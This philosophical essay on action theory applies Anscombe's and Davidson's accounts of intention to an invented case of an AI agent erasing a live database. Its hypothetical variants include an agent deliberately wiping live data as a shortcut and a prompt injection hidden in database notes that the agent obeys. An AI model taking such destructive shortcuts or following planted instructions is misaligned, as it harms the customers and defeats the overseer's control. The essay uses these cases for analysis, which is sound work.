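# When an Outcome Is an AI Agent's Own Action, and What It Then Answers For

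## Actions, outcomes and kinds of responsibility

The philosophy of action studies what it is for someone to do something, rather than have something happen to them. A passenger who elbows her way off a bus does something, but one who falls against her neighbour when the driver brakes does not, although both may leave a neighbour with the same bruise. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. His question is the usual starting point for the subject.

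Only some arm-risings are actions, since an arm may also go up because somebody tickles its sleeping owner. On the common reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the question is what the action has that the twitch lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume answered that a desire or an act of will causes the action, and many later philosophers have said that an intention does. Audi, in *Wittgenstein’s Subtraction Question*, regards causation by an intention as the most obvious answer but too simple as it stands. Donald Davidson held that an event is an action if the agent did it intentionally under some description, and others look for an attempt behind every action. Some philosophers deny that raising an arm is a rising with something added, just as red is not colour with something added.

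The answer matters because blame has to be directed at someone. Suppose a strong man seizes a woman's arm and forces it through the motions of a signal, and she resists but is too weak to stop him. In *Of Human Freedom*, von Wright (1984) argued that the signalling is his action and not hers. He took a different view of someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint. She may well say that she could not refuse, but she knew how to hand it over and understood what that meant, so the action was hers. Probably nobody will blame either woman, but only the second did something that she needs an excuse for, and she has an excellent one.

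Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, makes a similar point with an example in which one man hits another, who then knocks over a third. If the blow sends the second man tumbling into the third, a falling refrigerator could have done the same. If the blow provokes him and he lashes out at the wrong person, we can ask him why he did it and expect an answer, even if it is a bad one. Gardner adds that a man in mid-fall might still have been able to shout a warning, in which case he has to explain why he didn't, but he still doesn't have to explain the fall.

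### Results and consequences

Alvarez and Hyman (1998) hold in *Agents and their Actions* that an action is an agent's causing of an event. Borrowing terms from von Wright, they call that event the action's *result* and the effects of the result the action's *consequences*. The result of a killing is a death, and whatever the death goes on to cause, such as a funeral or a quarrel over the will, is a consequence. When the sun melts a piece of chocolate, the result is the chocolate's melting, and the stain on the tablecloth is a consequence.

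The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* reproduces a passage in which von Wright insisted that the link between an action and its result is logical, not causal. By definition, killing someone requires that they die, but the same killing could have happened without a funeral.

A single event can be the result of one action and a consequence of another. In an example from Alvarez and Hyman, Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever. The trap's opening is the result of her opening the trap and a consequence of her pulling the lever. Alvarez and Hyman count actions by their results, so they infer that she performed two actions. Davidson would have counted one action with two descriptions. The word "outcome" is convenient because it covers both results and consequences, but it obscures the difference between them. When an outcome surprises an agent, it is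 usually clear that the outcome was a consequence of something the agent did. People dispute whether it was also the result of something the agent did.

The dispute is easy to miss because ordinary nouns can be ambiguous. Alvarez and Hyman point out that "a movement of his finger" can mean his moving the finger or merely the finger's moving, and that arguments about action go wrong by switching between the two meanings. "Erasure" is ambiguous in the same way. If a log records the erasure of a file, we can conclude that the file is gone, but not that anyone erased it.

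### Four kinds of responsibility

Responsibility also comes in different kinds, the most minimal of which is *causal responsibility*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down, though nobody resents the gasket for it. People can also be responsible in only this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He clearly helped cause the explosion, but he may not be blameworthy for it.

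In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two further kinds of responsibility, which he thought people conflated when they spoke of moral responsibility. One is *attributability*. Behaviour has it when it comes from a person's values and so, as Levy paraphrases the idea in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, expresses who she is and where she stands. A landlord who leaves his tenants without heating because he thinks their comfort is not worth the money has shown what he cares about. Behaviour can be a person's own action without being attributable to him in this sense. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his craving but takes the drug anyway. Taking it is certainly his own action, but it is doubtful whether it shows where he stands.

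*Accountability* involves other people, who make demands on the agent and may blame or penalise an agent who fails to meet them. This raises the question of whether that treatment is fair. The standard example is a captain whose ship runs aground. Many other causes contributed to the wreck, but we single out the captain as the one who must answer for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the contrast as one between being responsible and holding someone responsible.

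Philosophers disagree about how far attributability can exist without accountability. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be a tyrant like his father and is glad of it. His cruelty fully expresses his values, but Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Attributionists hold him responsible because the cruelty reflects his judgements about other people, whatever produced those judgements. Some of them understand blame as a form of moral protest, which his victims can make whether or not he could have known better. The disagreement depends on the purpose of blame, since JoJo's history is a reason to withhold blame if it is mainly a sanction but counts for much less if it is mainly a protest.

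Gardner describes a man who has checked twenty times that his front door is locked and, under a compulsion, goes back to check again. The checking is clearly his own action, but Gardner thinks he cannot answer for it, because he can only report his compulsion and has no reason to give. If Gardner is right, showing that something was an agent's own action is not enough to show that the agent is the one to answer for it.

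*Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty, or to a duty to pay, under the law. It often follows moral judgement. Course notes from Pomona College on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart list mental incapacity and ignorance of what one was doing as conditions that normally excuse a person from punishment. But the law can impose strict liability, which ignores such excuses. Under a strict liability rule, a dairy that sells contaminated milk may owe a fine even if it took every reasonable care. Lawmakers can have practical reasons for such a rule, and a verdict under it is little evidence that the dairy deserves reproach.

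### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little human input at each step. Today it is usually a language model with tools. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. The tools are other programs, such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).

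An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes a next move, often preceded by some reasoning. If the move is a command, the surrounding software passes it to the right tool and adds the tool's output to the record, and the model writes another move. This continues until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or something stops it. The model only produces text, and other software carries out the commands that change files, databases or anything else.

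Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Without further prompting, the agent might look up what is showing, read reviews, consider what it has learned of the user's tastes and buy the ticket. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals, as in this example, while agents are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The result can therefore surprise people, since the step that goes wrong may be one that no human picked.

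Agency on their account is a matter of degree. They list seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings and the available behaviours
- having goals
- assigning expected values to the behaviours
- deciding between them
- planning and monitoring progress
- learning when events depart from expectation
- doing all this more or less independently

A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has some of these features to a low degree, and they see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. A coding agent has the features much more fully. The list is a good guide to which systems count as agents, but it doesn't settle which of the events that follow from running such a system are things the system did, so Wittgenstein's question returns.

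### The erased database

An invented case will make the question definite. A company keeps two databases. The live one holds its customers' records, and the other is an old test copy full of imaginary customers. An engineer asks an AI agent to clear the test database and goes to lunch. When she returns, the live database is empty. It could have happened in any of these ways:

1. *The shortcut.* The live records refer to the test records, and the system will not clear the test database until those references are gone. Removing them one by one would take hours. The agent erases the live database on purpose, which gets rid of them all at once.
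2. *The mix-up.* The two databases have almost the same name. The agent sends its erase command to the live one, taking it for the test one.
3. *The hidden link.* The agent clears the test database, exactly as the engineer asked. Years ago somebody set up a link that repeats every deletion in the live database, and nothing within the agent's reach mentions it.
4. *The double repair.* The test database has jammed. Either of two repairs would free it: resetting the test server, or erasing the live database, which has locked it. The system carries out whichever request arrives first and cancels the other. The agent has read this and sends both requests, and the erasure gets there first.
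5. *The fault.* The model has not yet written its first move. A bug in the surrounding software sends out an erase command left over from another job, under the agent's name, and the command reaches the live database.
6. *The planted instruction.* The agent reads the notes stored with the test database. A stranger has hidden a line in them which tells any AI agent to erase the live database as part of the clean-up. The agent treats the line as part of its orders and complies.

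The request and the loss are identical throughout, and only the route between them varies. Each time there are two things to ask. Did the agent erase the live database, or did the erasure merely happen to it or through it? And who, if anyone, should answer to the customers? (Words like "on purpose" and "taking it for" describe the cases in the way an engineer reading the logs would. Whether a language model can intend or mistake anything in the full sense is a dispute of its own.)

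Some of these erasures are unintended but attempted outcomes, a phrase with two readings. It can mean an outcome that the agent was not aiming at, but that came about through an attempt at something else. In Davidson's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and in doing so alerts a burglar. The mix-up and the hidden link also fit this reading, because in each the agent was trying to clear the test database and the attempt erased live data. In the mix-up, however, the agent sends the command to the live database, believing it to be the test one, whereas in the hidden link the command reaches the test database and the damage comes afterwards.

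On the other reading, the agent was trying for the outcome that occurred but did not intend that one in particular. Suppose a student applies for two scholarships, one in chemistry and one in physics, knowing that winning either automatically cancels her application for the other. She is trying for both. If she intends to win the chemistry scholarship, she presumably intends to win the physics one too, and then she intends two things she knows she cannot have together. One way to avoid this is to say that she tries for each but intends only to win one or the other. The double repair is similar. One of the agent's two requests was to erase the live database, so it certainly tried for the erasure, but it is doubtful whether it intended it.

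The other three variants fall under neither reading. In the shortcut, the agent chose the erasure as its means, so it intended the erasure as well as attempting it. In the fault, no attempt by the agent led to the erasure. The planted instruction is harder to place because the aim came from a stranger's hidden line. That line openly names the live database, so the agent is not mistaken about its target, and insofar as it is trying to do anything, it is trying to erase that database. If the stranger had disguised the live database as the test one, the case would be a mix-up that somebody else had arranged.

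## Being intentional under some description

In the mix-up, the AI agent set out to clear the test database and emptied the live one. We would not say that it erased the live database intentionally, but the erasure may still be something the agent did. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both argued that a single act has many true descriptions, and that a person may do it intentionally under one and unintentionally under another.

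Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gives the example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, because there is only one plank and one bit of sawing. If Smith complains, "I didn't know it was yours" may be a good excuse, but it would be absurd for the man to deny that he sawed Smith's plank.

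Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, adds that intentions can be vague. Someone who means to put a book on the table puts it in one exact spot, but usually does not mean to put it in that exact spot. The description under which someone intends an act may also not fit what she does. In a slip of the pen, for example, she writes something other than what she meant to write.

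### The question "Why?"

To identify the descriptions under which an action is intentional, Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, since it begins with a question people ask one another.

The difficulty is in the words "a certain sense". Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates three things that "Why?" can ask for. If I say the canteen has chips today and you ask why, you may want my evidence, such as the menu on the door. If the lights go out and you ask why, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man walks out of a lecture and you ask why, you probably want his reason, such as needing coffee. Anscombe's question is the one about reasons, but she saw that this explanation is circular, because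 "reason for acting" is no clearer than the sense of "Why?" it is meant to explain.

We also cannot separate reasons from causes by their timing. A man who is asked why he knocked a cup off the table may say that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Another who is asked why he killed someone may say, "He killed my father." Both answers mention something earlier, but only the second gives a reason for acting.

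Anscombe therefore looked at how a person can reject the question. The main way is to say "I was not aware I was doing that". The man with the saw can say this about the squeaking noise he is making, or about sawing Smith's plank, but hardly about sawing a plank. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money is in his pocket. A man who knows he is doodling and has no reason for it is still doodling intentionally.

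### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a regime that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has told the man that the water is poisoned and that he expects a better government to follow their deaths. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his shadow on a rockery looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

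All these facts truly answer the question of what the man is doing, and asking "Why?" puts some of them in order. He is moving his arm because he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people in the house. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, each answer is often a further description of the same action. In the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, the man is also asked why he is contracting his muscles and clicking out a rhythm. He replies that he did not realise he was doing that, so these descriptions are true but are not part of the series. Anscombe concluded that the man has performed one action, which is intentional under several descriptions, each stating his intention in doing what the previous one describes.

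Anscombe then supposed that the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. This isn't the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional, but she immediately asked whether a man can settle what his intentions were just by saying what they were. Outcomes that someone foresees but doesn't aim at are hard for any account of intention to handle. In *Intention*, Ferrero imagines an electrician who switches on a lamp to test a circuit, knowing that it will light up the room but having no interest in that. Ferrero asks whether lighting up the room is unintentional in the same way as alerting a prowler she knows nothing about. We need not answer that question to conclude that she lit up the room, because she certainly flipped the switch intentionally.

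### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally "without observation". In the same way, you can usually tell whether your knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle that you have learned to associate with bent knees. Someone writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is doing, although she would have to look to find out whether the chalk was leaving a mark.

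This gave Anscombe a way to identify some involuntary movements without relying on the idea of intention. When someone's leg jerks as they fall asleep, they know without observation that it jerked, but they cannot know in that way what made it jerk. By contrast, someone who opens a door because she heard a knock knows without observing herself that the knock is why she opened it, though she needed her ears to learn of the knock.

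A person's knowledge of what she is doing is practical in the way a shopping list is. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, his shopping is wrong, and correcting the list would not fix the mistake. Anscombe compared this knowledge to that of someone who directs a building project without seeing it, and she asked how it could be knowledge if the builders did not carry out the orders.

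Davidson's example of the carbon copies illustrates the worry. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten copies at once, and doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he may well be making ten copies intentionally, although all he knows is that he is trying. Speaks also gives an example of the reverse problem, in which a drunk can feel himself falling, and know without observation that he is falling because he is dizzy, but is not falling on purpose.

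Speaks takes one repair from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, which requires only that anyone who does something intentionally does *something* in the belief that she is doing it. The man with the carbon paper meets this requirement, since he believes that he is writing. The weaker requirement is plausible, but we can't use it to identify which descriptions are the intentional ones, because someone who unknowingly alerts a burglar by flipping a switch also believes that she is flipping a switch. Speaks suspects that Anscombe has the explanation backwards, and that we have this special knowledge of what we are doing because we are doing it intentionally. If so, her remarks about knowledge constrain theories of intention but can't replace such a theory.

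### Davidson's argument

Davidson turned Anscombe's point about descriptions into a test for what counts as an action at all. "Agency" (1971), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), begins with him waking to the sound of somebody practising the violin. He gets up, washes, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while reaching for the newspaper. Davidson asks what distinguishes the things he did that morning from the things that happened to him.

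His first premise is that whatever a person does intentionally, she does as an agent. Tripping normally happens to people, but a clown who trips on purpose is doing something. Some verbs, such as "lie" and "cheat", apply only to intentional actions, so saying that a man lied implies that he acted.

A person can be the agent of something she did not do intentionally. Davidson compared three ways of spilling coffee. A man may spill it on purpose, he may spill the contents of his cup on purpose while thinking it is tea, or someone may jog his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but when someone jogs his hand, the spilling is not his action. When he mistakes the coffee for tea, the spilling is his action, though he does not spill the coffee intentionally.

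According to Davidson, the man who thinks he has tea and the man who means to spill coffee are both doing something intentionally, namely emptying the cup, while the man whose hand somebody jogs is not. But the intention behind emptying the cup makes spilling the coffee an action only if the two are the same act. Davidson therefore needed the further premise that there was one event with two descriptions, as there was one piece of sawing in Anscombe's example.

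Davidson supported this with the example of Hamlet, who stabs the man hiding behind the arras (a wall hanging) and so kills Polonius. Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the arras but did not intentionally kill Polonius, even though they were the same man and there was only one killing. If we sorted killings into intentional and unintentional ones, this one would have to go in both groups. Davidson inferred that there is no class of intentional actions. We can call an action intentional or unintentional only under a particular description.

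Mistakes are a useful check on this, because some of them cannot be intentional when described as mistakes. To misread a sign is to fail to read it as one meant to, and nobody can intend that. A person can pretend to misread a sign, or write down a total she knows is wrong, but then she has not misread or miscalculated anything. Yet misreading a sign is a way of reading it, and miscalculating is a way of calculating. Davidson counted these mistakes as actions too, because the reading and the calculating are intentional.

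Donald Davidson held that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what she did was intentional under some description. Suppose an officer torpedoes a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz*, and sinks the *Bismarck*, another German battleship of the Second World War. He did not intend to sink the *Bismarck*, but sinking it was the same event as his intentional attempt to sink the ship he took for the *Tirpitz*. Sinking the *Bismarck* was therefore his action.

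### What depends on the description

It may seem odd that a test which relies so heavily on descriptions should tell us something about the event itself. A little notation makes the reason plain. Let I(x, e, d) mean that person x did event e intentionally under description d, and let A(x, e) mean that x was the agent of e. Davidson's criterion is then:

A(x, e) if and only if there is some description d such that d is true of e and I(x, e, d).

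Whether I(x, e, d) holds depends on d. It may hold when d is "sinking the ship in the periscope" and fail when d is "sinking the *Bismarck*". But the criterion requires only that some true description of the event be suitable, and an event has the same true descriptions however we refer to it. So if the officer was the agent of the sinking of the ship in the periscope, he was also the agent of the sinking of the *Bismarck*, because the two phrases describe the same event.

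Pen names work in a similar way. Many readers know George Orwell by that name but have never heard of Eric Blair. Whether they know him by a given name depends on the name, but whether they know him by at least one name is a fact about the man, whatever we call him. Philosophers call "did it intentionally" an *intensional* context because swapping two names for the same thing can make a true sentence false. They call "was the agent of" *extensional* because the swap doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

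Davidson concluded from this that it only makes sense to ask whether a particular instance of knocking over a policeman is an action, since some instances are actions and others are accidents on an icy pavement. He was less happy that his criterion refers to sentences and descriptions when its subject is people and what they do. He thought a better version would have to wait for an account of how sentences about beliefs and intentions work.

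### The rug and the torpedo button

Davidson distinguished two events in his example of stumbling while crossing a room. By walking as he did, he caused himself to trip, so he tripped himself, and that was his action, though an unintentional one. The tripping was an effect of that action. He drew this distinction in reply to an apparent counterexample. He tripped in the course of intentionally crossing the room, which seems to make the trip part of something he did intentionally, and so an action.

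Anscombe (2005), in *Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'*, was not sure that Davidson's criterion excludes the trip. The trip would be intentional under the description "part of the walk" if every part of an intentional walk across a room were intentional under that description, but this is doubtful. A walker can explain why he put his left foot where he did by saying that he was on his way to breakfast, but he can't explain the trip that way. Similarly, a singer may cough in the middle of a song without the cough becoming part of what she intentionally sang. So Davidson can exclude the trip, but only by relying on something like Anscombe's question "Why?".

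Her complaint about omissions is harder to answer. She held that omissions are often actions, and the criterion seems to exclude them. Davidson was willing to count standing fast as a bodily movement, which accounts for a sentry who deliberately stays where he is, but not for a nurse who forgets to give a patient his medicine, since it is hard to see under what description she did that intentionally. Similarly, if an AI agent never checks which database it is connected to, its failure to check might not be an action by Davidson's test, even if the erasure that followed was one.

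In the easier case of the torpedo button, an officer presses a button to call a steward for tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Davidson held that the officer sank the ship, because he pressed the button intentionally and an agent causes whatever his actions cause (Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect). If a wave had thrown him against the button, the torpedo would still have sunk the ship, but he would not have been the agent. Whether he wanted to sink the ship makes little difference, since even an officer who had wanted to for years would not have sunk it by falling against the button. The fault in the database example is more like the wave, because the command went out under the agent's name but nothing the agent did sent it.

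### Hyman's objection

In *Acts and Intentions*, John Hyman objects that Davidson's argument does not show that every act is intentional under some description. Davidson's criterion implies both that a person is the agent of an event if it is intentional under some description, and that the event is intentional under some description if she is its agent. The three spillings support the first claim well but the second much less. One of them is not intentional under any description and is not an action, but that does not show that an event must be intentional under some description to be an action.

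Possible exceptions are easy to find. A woman reading a letter winds a strand of hair round her finger. If asked why, she says she didn't know she was doing it. She need not have been intentionally doing anything else by winding it, either. Still, nobody moved her hand for her, and it would be strange to say that the winding merely happened to her.

The best reply for Davidson is that his criterion can be read as a hypothesis, which we should judge by how many cases it sorts correctly and how well it explains them. At the start of "Agency" he said that he would assume a fairly definite class of actions, and he admitted that one drawback was "the setting aside of large classes of exceptions". The criterion explains the mistakes very well. Some idle movements also satisfy it, since a woman who knows that she is playing with her hair, but has no particular reason for it, is doing so intentionally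 by Anscombe's standard.

A defender of Davidson can answer the remaining counterexamples with a medieval distinction that Anscombe revived. Aucouturier (2022), in *Human action*, quotes her contrast between a *human action*, which is under the command of reason, and a mere *act of a human being*, such as idly stroking one's beard. If Davidson was writing about human action, then unnoticed hair-winding is not a counterexample, because it belongs only to the wider class of acts of a human being.

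This is a fair defence, but it makes the criterion less useful. An event that fails the test could now be either a mere happening or an act of the humbler sort, and we can't tell which from the test. Anscombe would not have fully accepted the defence. According to Aucouturier, she did not hold that every human action is intentional under some description, and she thought that people can be accountable for things they did without noticing. She also rejected the attempt to mark off actions as a class of events. She thought that human actions and the question "Why?" belong together in the same way as written words and the question "What does it say?" It would be a mistake to think of words as a class of chalk marks about which we happen, for some undiscovered reason, to ask that question.

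Hyman's objection matters most when we can find no intentional description, as in the case of the fault. We would then need a further reason to deny that the agent acted, such as that the model had not yet produced anything. When there is an intentional description, we use only the first half of the criterion, which his objection doesn't affect.

### Intention left unexplained

Davidson acknowledged that the criterion explains little. To define agency in terms of intention, he wrote, is to analyse the obscure by appeal to the more obscure. He then looked for an account that used only causation. Causation explains how a woman who moves her finger also turns on a light, since the movement causes the light to come on. It doesn't explain what makes moving the finger her action. If she causes the movement by doing something else, we need to understand that other action. If she causes it by something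 that is not an action, we have an even more mysterious idea to explain. And if her causing the movement is just her moving the finger, saying that she caused it explains nothing further.

Davidson ended "Agency" without an analysis of agency that did not appeal to intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often portray him as having reduced intentional action to its mental causes, but he never claimed to have done so and doubted that anyone could, because the right beliefs and desires may cause the right movement by a fluke, without making it intentional.

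Every verdict under the criterion about an AI agent therefore depends on whether a language model with tools can do things intentionally. If it can, the criterion separates what the agent did from what merely happened through it. If it can't, none of the six database variants includes an action by the agent, not even the shortcut, where the agent appears to erase the live database deliberately.

### The verdict on the mix-up

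Suppose the live database is named crm-10 and the test copy is named crm-01, and the agent confuses them and sends the command to erase crm-10. "Clearing the test database" cannot be the description that makes this its action, because the agent did not clear the test database. Ferrero points out that nobody can have intentionally done what she did not do. Someone who pushes at a stuck switch has not intentionally flipped it, though she may have intentionally moved her finger. We need a description that is true of what happened and under which the agent did it on purpose.

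An example of Anscombe's shows how to look for a description under which an act is intentional. A man aimed at what he took for a stag and shot his father. "He aimed at his father" is false if it describes the target as he conceived it. But he was also aiming at a dark patch against the leaves, and he would have agreed that he was. That patch was his father's hat, with his father's head in it, so in a sense he did aim at his father.

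In the mix-up, the database's name takes the place of the dark patch. We can't ask why the agent erased the test database, because it didn't. If we ask why it erased the live database, the answer is that it did not know it was doing so. But if we ask why it erased crm-10, the answer is that the engineer had asked it to clear the test database and it thought crm-10 was the one she meant. Erasing crm-10 was therefore intentional. Since crm-10 was the live database, erasing crm-10 and erasing the live database were the same action, just as the officer's sinking the ship in his periscope was his sinking the *Bismarck*.

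This holds even if we reject Davidson's view that an act and its effects give us many descriptions of a single action. Alvarez and Hyman, who count actions by their results, should agree with him here, because the emptying of crm-10 and the emptying of the live database were one event. But the agent must have picked out the live database in some way. Anscombe added that if the hunter had been hallucinating the entire scene, he would not have been aiming at his father, even if the bullet had hit him. Similarly, an AI agent might make up the name of a database that does not exist, and the surrounding software might then send the command to the live database by default. The agent would not have been aiming at the live database under any description, and we could call the erasure its action only by tracing the consequences of its command.

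The mix-up as it stands requires no such tracing. If the agent can do anything intentionally, then it erased the live database, and did so unintentionally. Davidson observed that when we say someone did a thing, we are usually accusing her or assigning responsibility, and when we mention her intention, we are usually excusing or justifying her. The engineer can truly say that the agent erased her customers' records, though the agent may be excused because it mistook them for the test copy.

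## How an act takes in its consequences

In the hidden link case, the AI agent sends its command to the test database, which empties as the engineer wanted. A forgotten link then repeats the deletion in the live database. The agent never picked out the live database, by name or in any other way, so this case lacks the kind of description that settled the mix-up case. If the agent erased the live records at all, it did so because something else it did had that effect.

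We often describe what people do by what their actions cause. In Davidson's example, a man who moves his finger also flicks a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. He doesn't know the prowler is there, but alerting him is still something he does. Feinberg called this the *accordion effect* because we can squeeze the description down to the finger movement or pull it out to include the prowler. The man must have moved his finger intentionally under some description, but he needs no further intention, since beyond that point, Davidson wrote, "an agent causes what his actions cause".

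Feinberg's own version was narrower, as Fockner (2013) explains in *What is the accordion effect?* If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who dies of a heart attack, we can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, or simply that Peter killed Paul. Feinberg required a verb like "kill", whose meaning includes causing something. When a driver runs a red light and causes an accident, we can't redescribe the act this way, because there is no verb "to accident". Even when there is a verb, it may not fit, since getting a man to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger.

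The philosopher Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial. Fockner replies that Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary sentences about what people did assign responsibility by implicitly claiming that those people caused something. Sentences that mention the cause openly did not serve that purpose. Davidson worked in the other direction, from an act to its effects, and for that, "caused the live database to be erased" works as well as "erased the live database".

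Davidson thought the accordion effect was a mark of agency. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did, although its movement caused the breakage. We do say that the ball broke it, which he took as shorthand for the ball's motion causing the breakage. So one test of whether an event was someone's action is whether we can attribute its effects to her.

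He did not think this was an analysis of agency. It works only in some cases, and it doesn't explain what makes the first action, such as moving a finger, an action.

The mark is also less reliable than the bat example suggests. A drought can ruin a farmer by killing his crops, and a software update can erase someone's photographs by resetting her phone. Davidson could say these sentences are shorthand too, but then we need another way to tell which sentences are shorthand. An engineer who says an AI agent erased a database may mean "erased" in the same sense as when she says an update erased photographs.

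*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants preferred to assign causality and blame to a human rather than to an AI, even when both performed the same action.

### The queen and the king

A queen moves her hand so that poison pours into the king's ear, and he dies. She killed him by moving her hand, but it is not obvious how the killing is related to the movement.

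One possibility is that the movement caused the killing. Davidson objected that the queen would then have caused herself to kill the king, and we could ask how she did that. The only answer is that she moved her hand, which was already enough to kill him, so there was no need for a further action. Another possibility is that the killing is a longer event, which begins with the movement and ends with the death. Davidson rejected this too, with an argument that we can set out in four steps:

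1. The queen's moving her hand was her doing something that caused the king's death.
2. Doing something that causes a death is the same as causing a death.
3. In a case like this, causing a death is the same as killing.
4. So the queen's moving her hand was her killing the king.

If this is right, the killing took no longer than the movement. Pulling out the accordion lengthens only the description of the act. Davidson concluded that we only ever move our bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. He later added that this is misleading out of context, because moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.

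Alvarez and Hyman reject the second step. They agree that the queen did something that caused a death if and only if she caused a death. But it doesn't follow that her doing that thing was her causing the death. They conclude that Davidson assumed this identity when he needed to prove it.

Davidson also suggested that it was absurd to think the queen had anything left to do once she had moved her hand. Alvarez and Hyman agree that she had nothing left to do, but they don't think it follows that there was only one action. When a white billiard ball strikes a red one, the strike may be all that has to happen for the red ball to start moving, yet the strike and the start of the motion are two events. Since Alvarez and Hyman think of an action as the causing of an event, they count two actions by the queen, causing her hand to move and causing the death. The second required nothing more of her,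 because the death followed from the movement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good objection to Davidson's proof, though his conclusion could still be true. It seems true that the queen moved her hand before she killed the king. If the movement was the killing, we can substitute one for the other and conclude that she moved her hand before she moved her hand. A defender can reply that this is only an odd way of speaking, like saying that a man married his widow. He did marry her, though she wasn't a widow at the time.

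Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, looks for a compromise. John Wilkes Booth shot President Lincoln with a pistol and pulled the trigger with his finger, but he didn't pull the trigger with a pistol. This suggests that the shooting and the pulling were different events. But Booth had done his part once he pulled the trigger, and Lincoln would still have died even if Booth himself had died a moment later.

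Pietroski compares Booth's shooting of Lincoln to a row of falling dominoes. The fall of the first domino is part of the fall of the whole row, and it causes the rest. Similarly, Booth performed one action, which was part of both the pulling of the trigger and the shooting, but the shooting also included the bullet's flight. If so, Davidson was right that Booth performed only one action, and his opponents are right that a shooting lasts longer than the pulling of a trigger.

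### What depends on the count

How many actions the queen performed makes little difference to how much she has to answer for. On all of these views, she killed the king. Davidson said that when we extend an agent's responsibility to the consequences of an action, we point out what that action led to rather than add a new one. Alvarez and Hyman do add an action, but no malice or further decision, so their view is no reason to punish her more severely.

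The count does affect when and where we say she did it. In Alvarez and Hyman's example, she poisoned the king on Tuesday in Elsinore and he died on Thursday in Horsholm. If the killing was the movement of her hand, it was over on Tuesday, while the king was still alive. Davidson later abandoned his first solution to this puzzle. Alvarez and Hyman say that she killed the king that week in Denmark, and that if the law needs a more exact answer, it will have to stipulate one.

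A letter to *The Economist* described a programmer in Bangalore who repairs software on a computer in London by satellite. The writer thought it no longer mattered where the repair took place. Location might matter to a court if an AI agent running in one country erased records in another, but the court would need a legal rule to decide where the erasure took place, because counting the agent's actions would not settle that.

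How we count actions also matters to anyone who accepts Davidson's criterion that an action must be intentional under some description. Suppose Jessica pulls a lever without knowing that it opens a trap. If she performed one action, it meets the criterion because it was intentional under the description "pulling the lever". If opening the trap was a separate action, it may not have been intentional under any description. Alvarez and Hyman can accept this because they think some actions are not. But if we combined their count with Davidson's criterion, we would have to say that Jessica did not open the trap, although she plainly did. Anyone who wants to keep the criterion therefore has a good reason to count actions as Davidson did.

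### Where an AI agent's action begins

The queen killed the king by pouring the poison, and she poured it by moving her hand. It seems that this series must start somewhere, because if she always had to do something else first, she could never begin. A *basic action* is one that someone doesn't do by doing something else. Davidson thought our basic actions are bodily movements, in a sense broad enough to include standing still and making a decision. An AI agent that works on databases has no body to move, but its basic action might be producing text, issuing a command or changing the outside system.

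Producing text is the closest parallel to moving a hand, since text is all that the model produces. Alvarez and Hyman give a reason to think that a woman doesn't raise her arm by making something happen in her brain. Suppose that, in an experiment, she raises her arm because she wants the brain events that precede the movement to occur. By raising it she ensures that they *have* occurred, but they came first, and parts of her body caused them. The computations that lead to a piece of text are likewise the work of the model's parts, which is a reason not to trace the model's action back to them.

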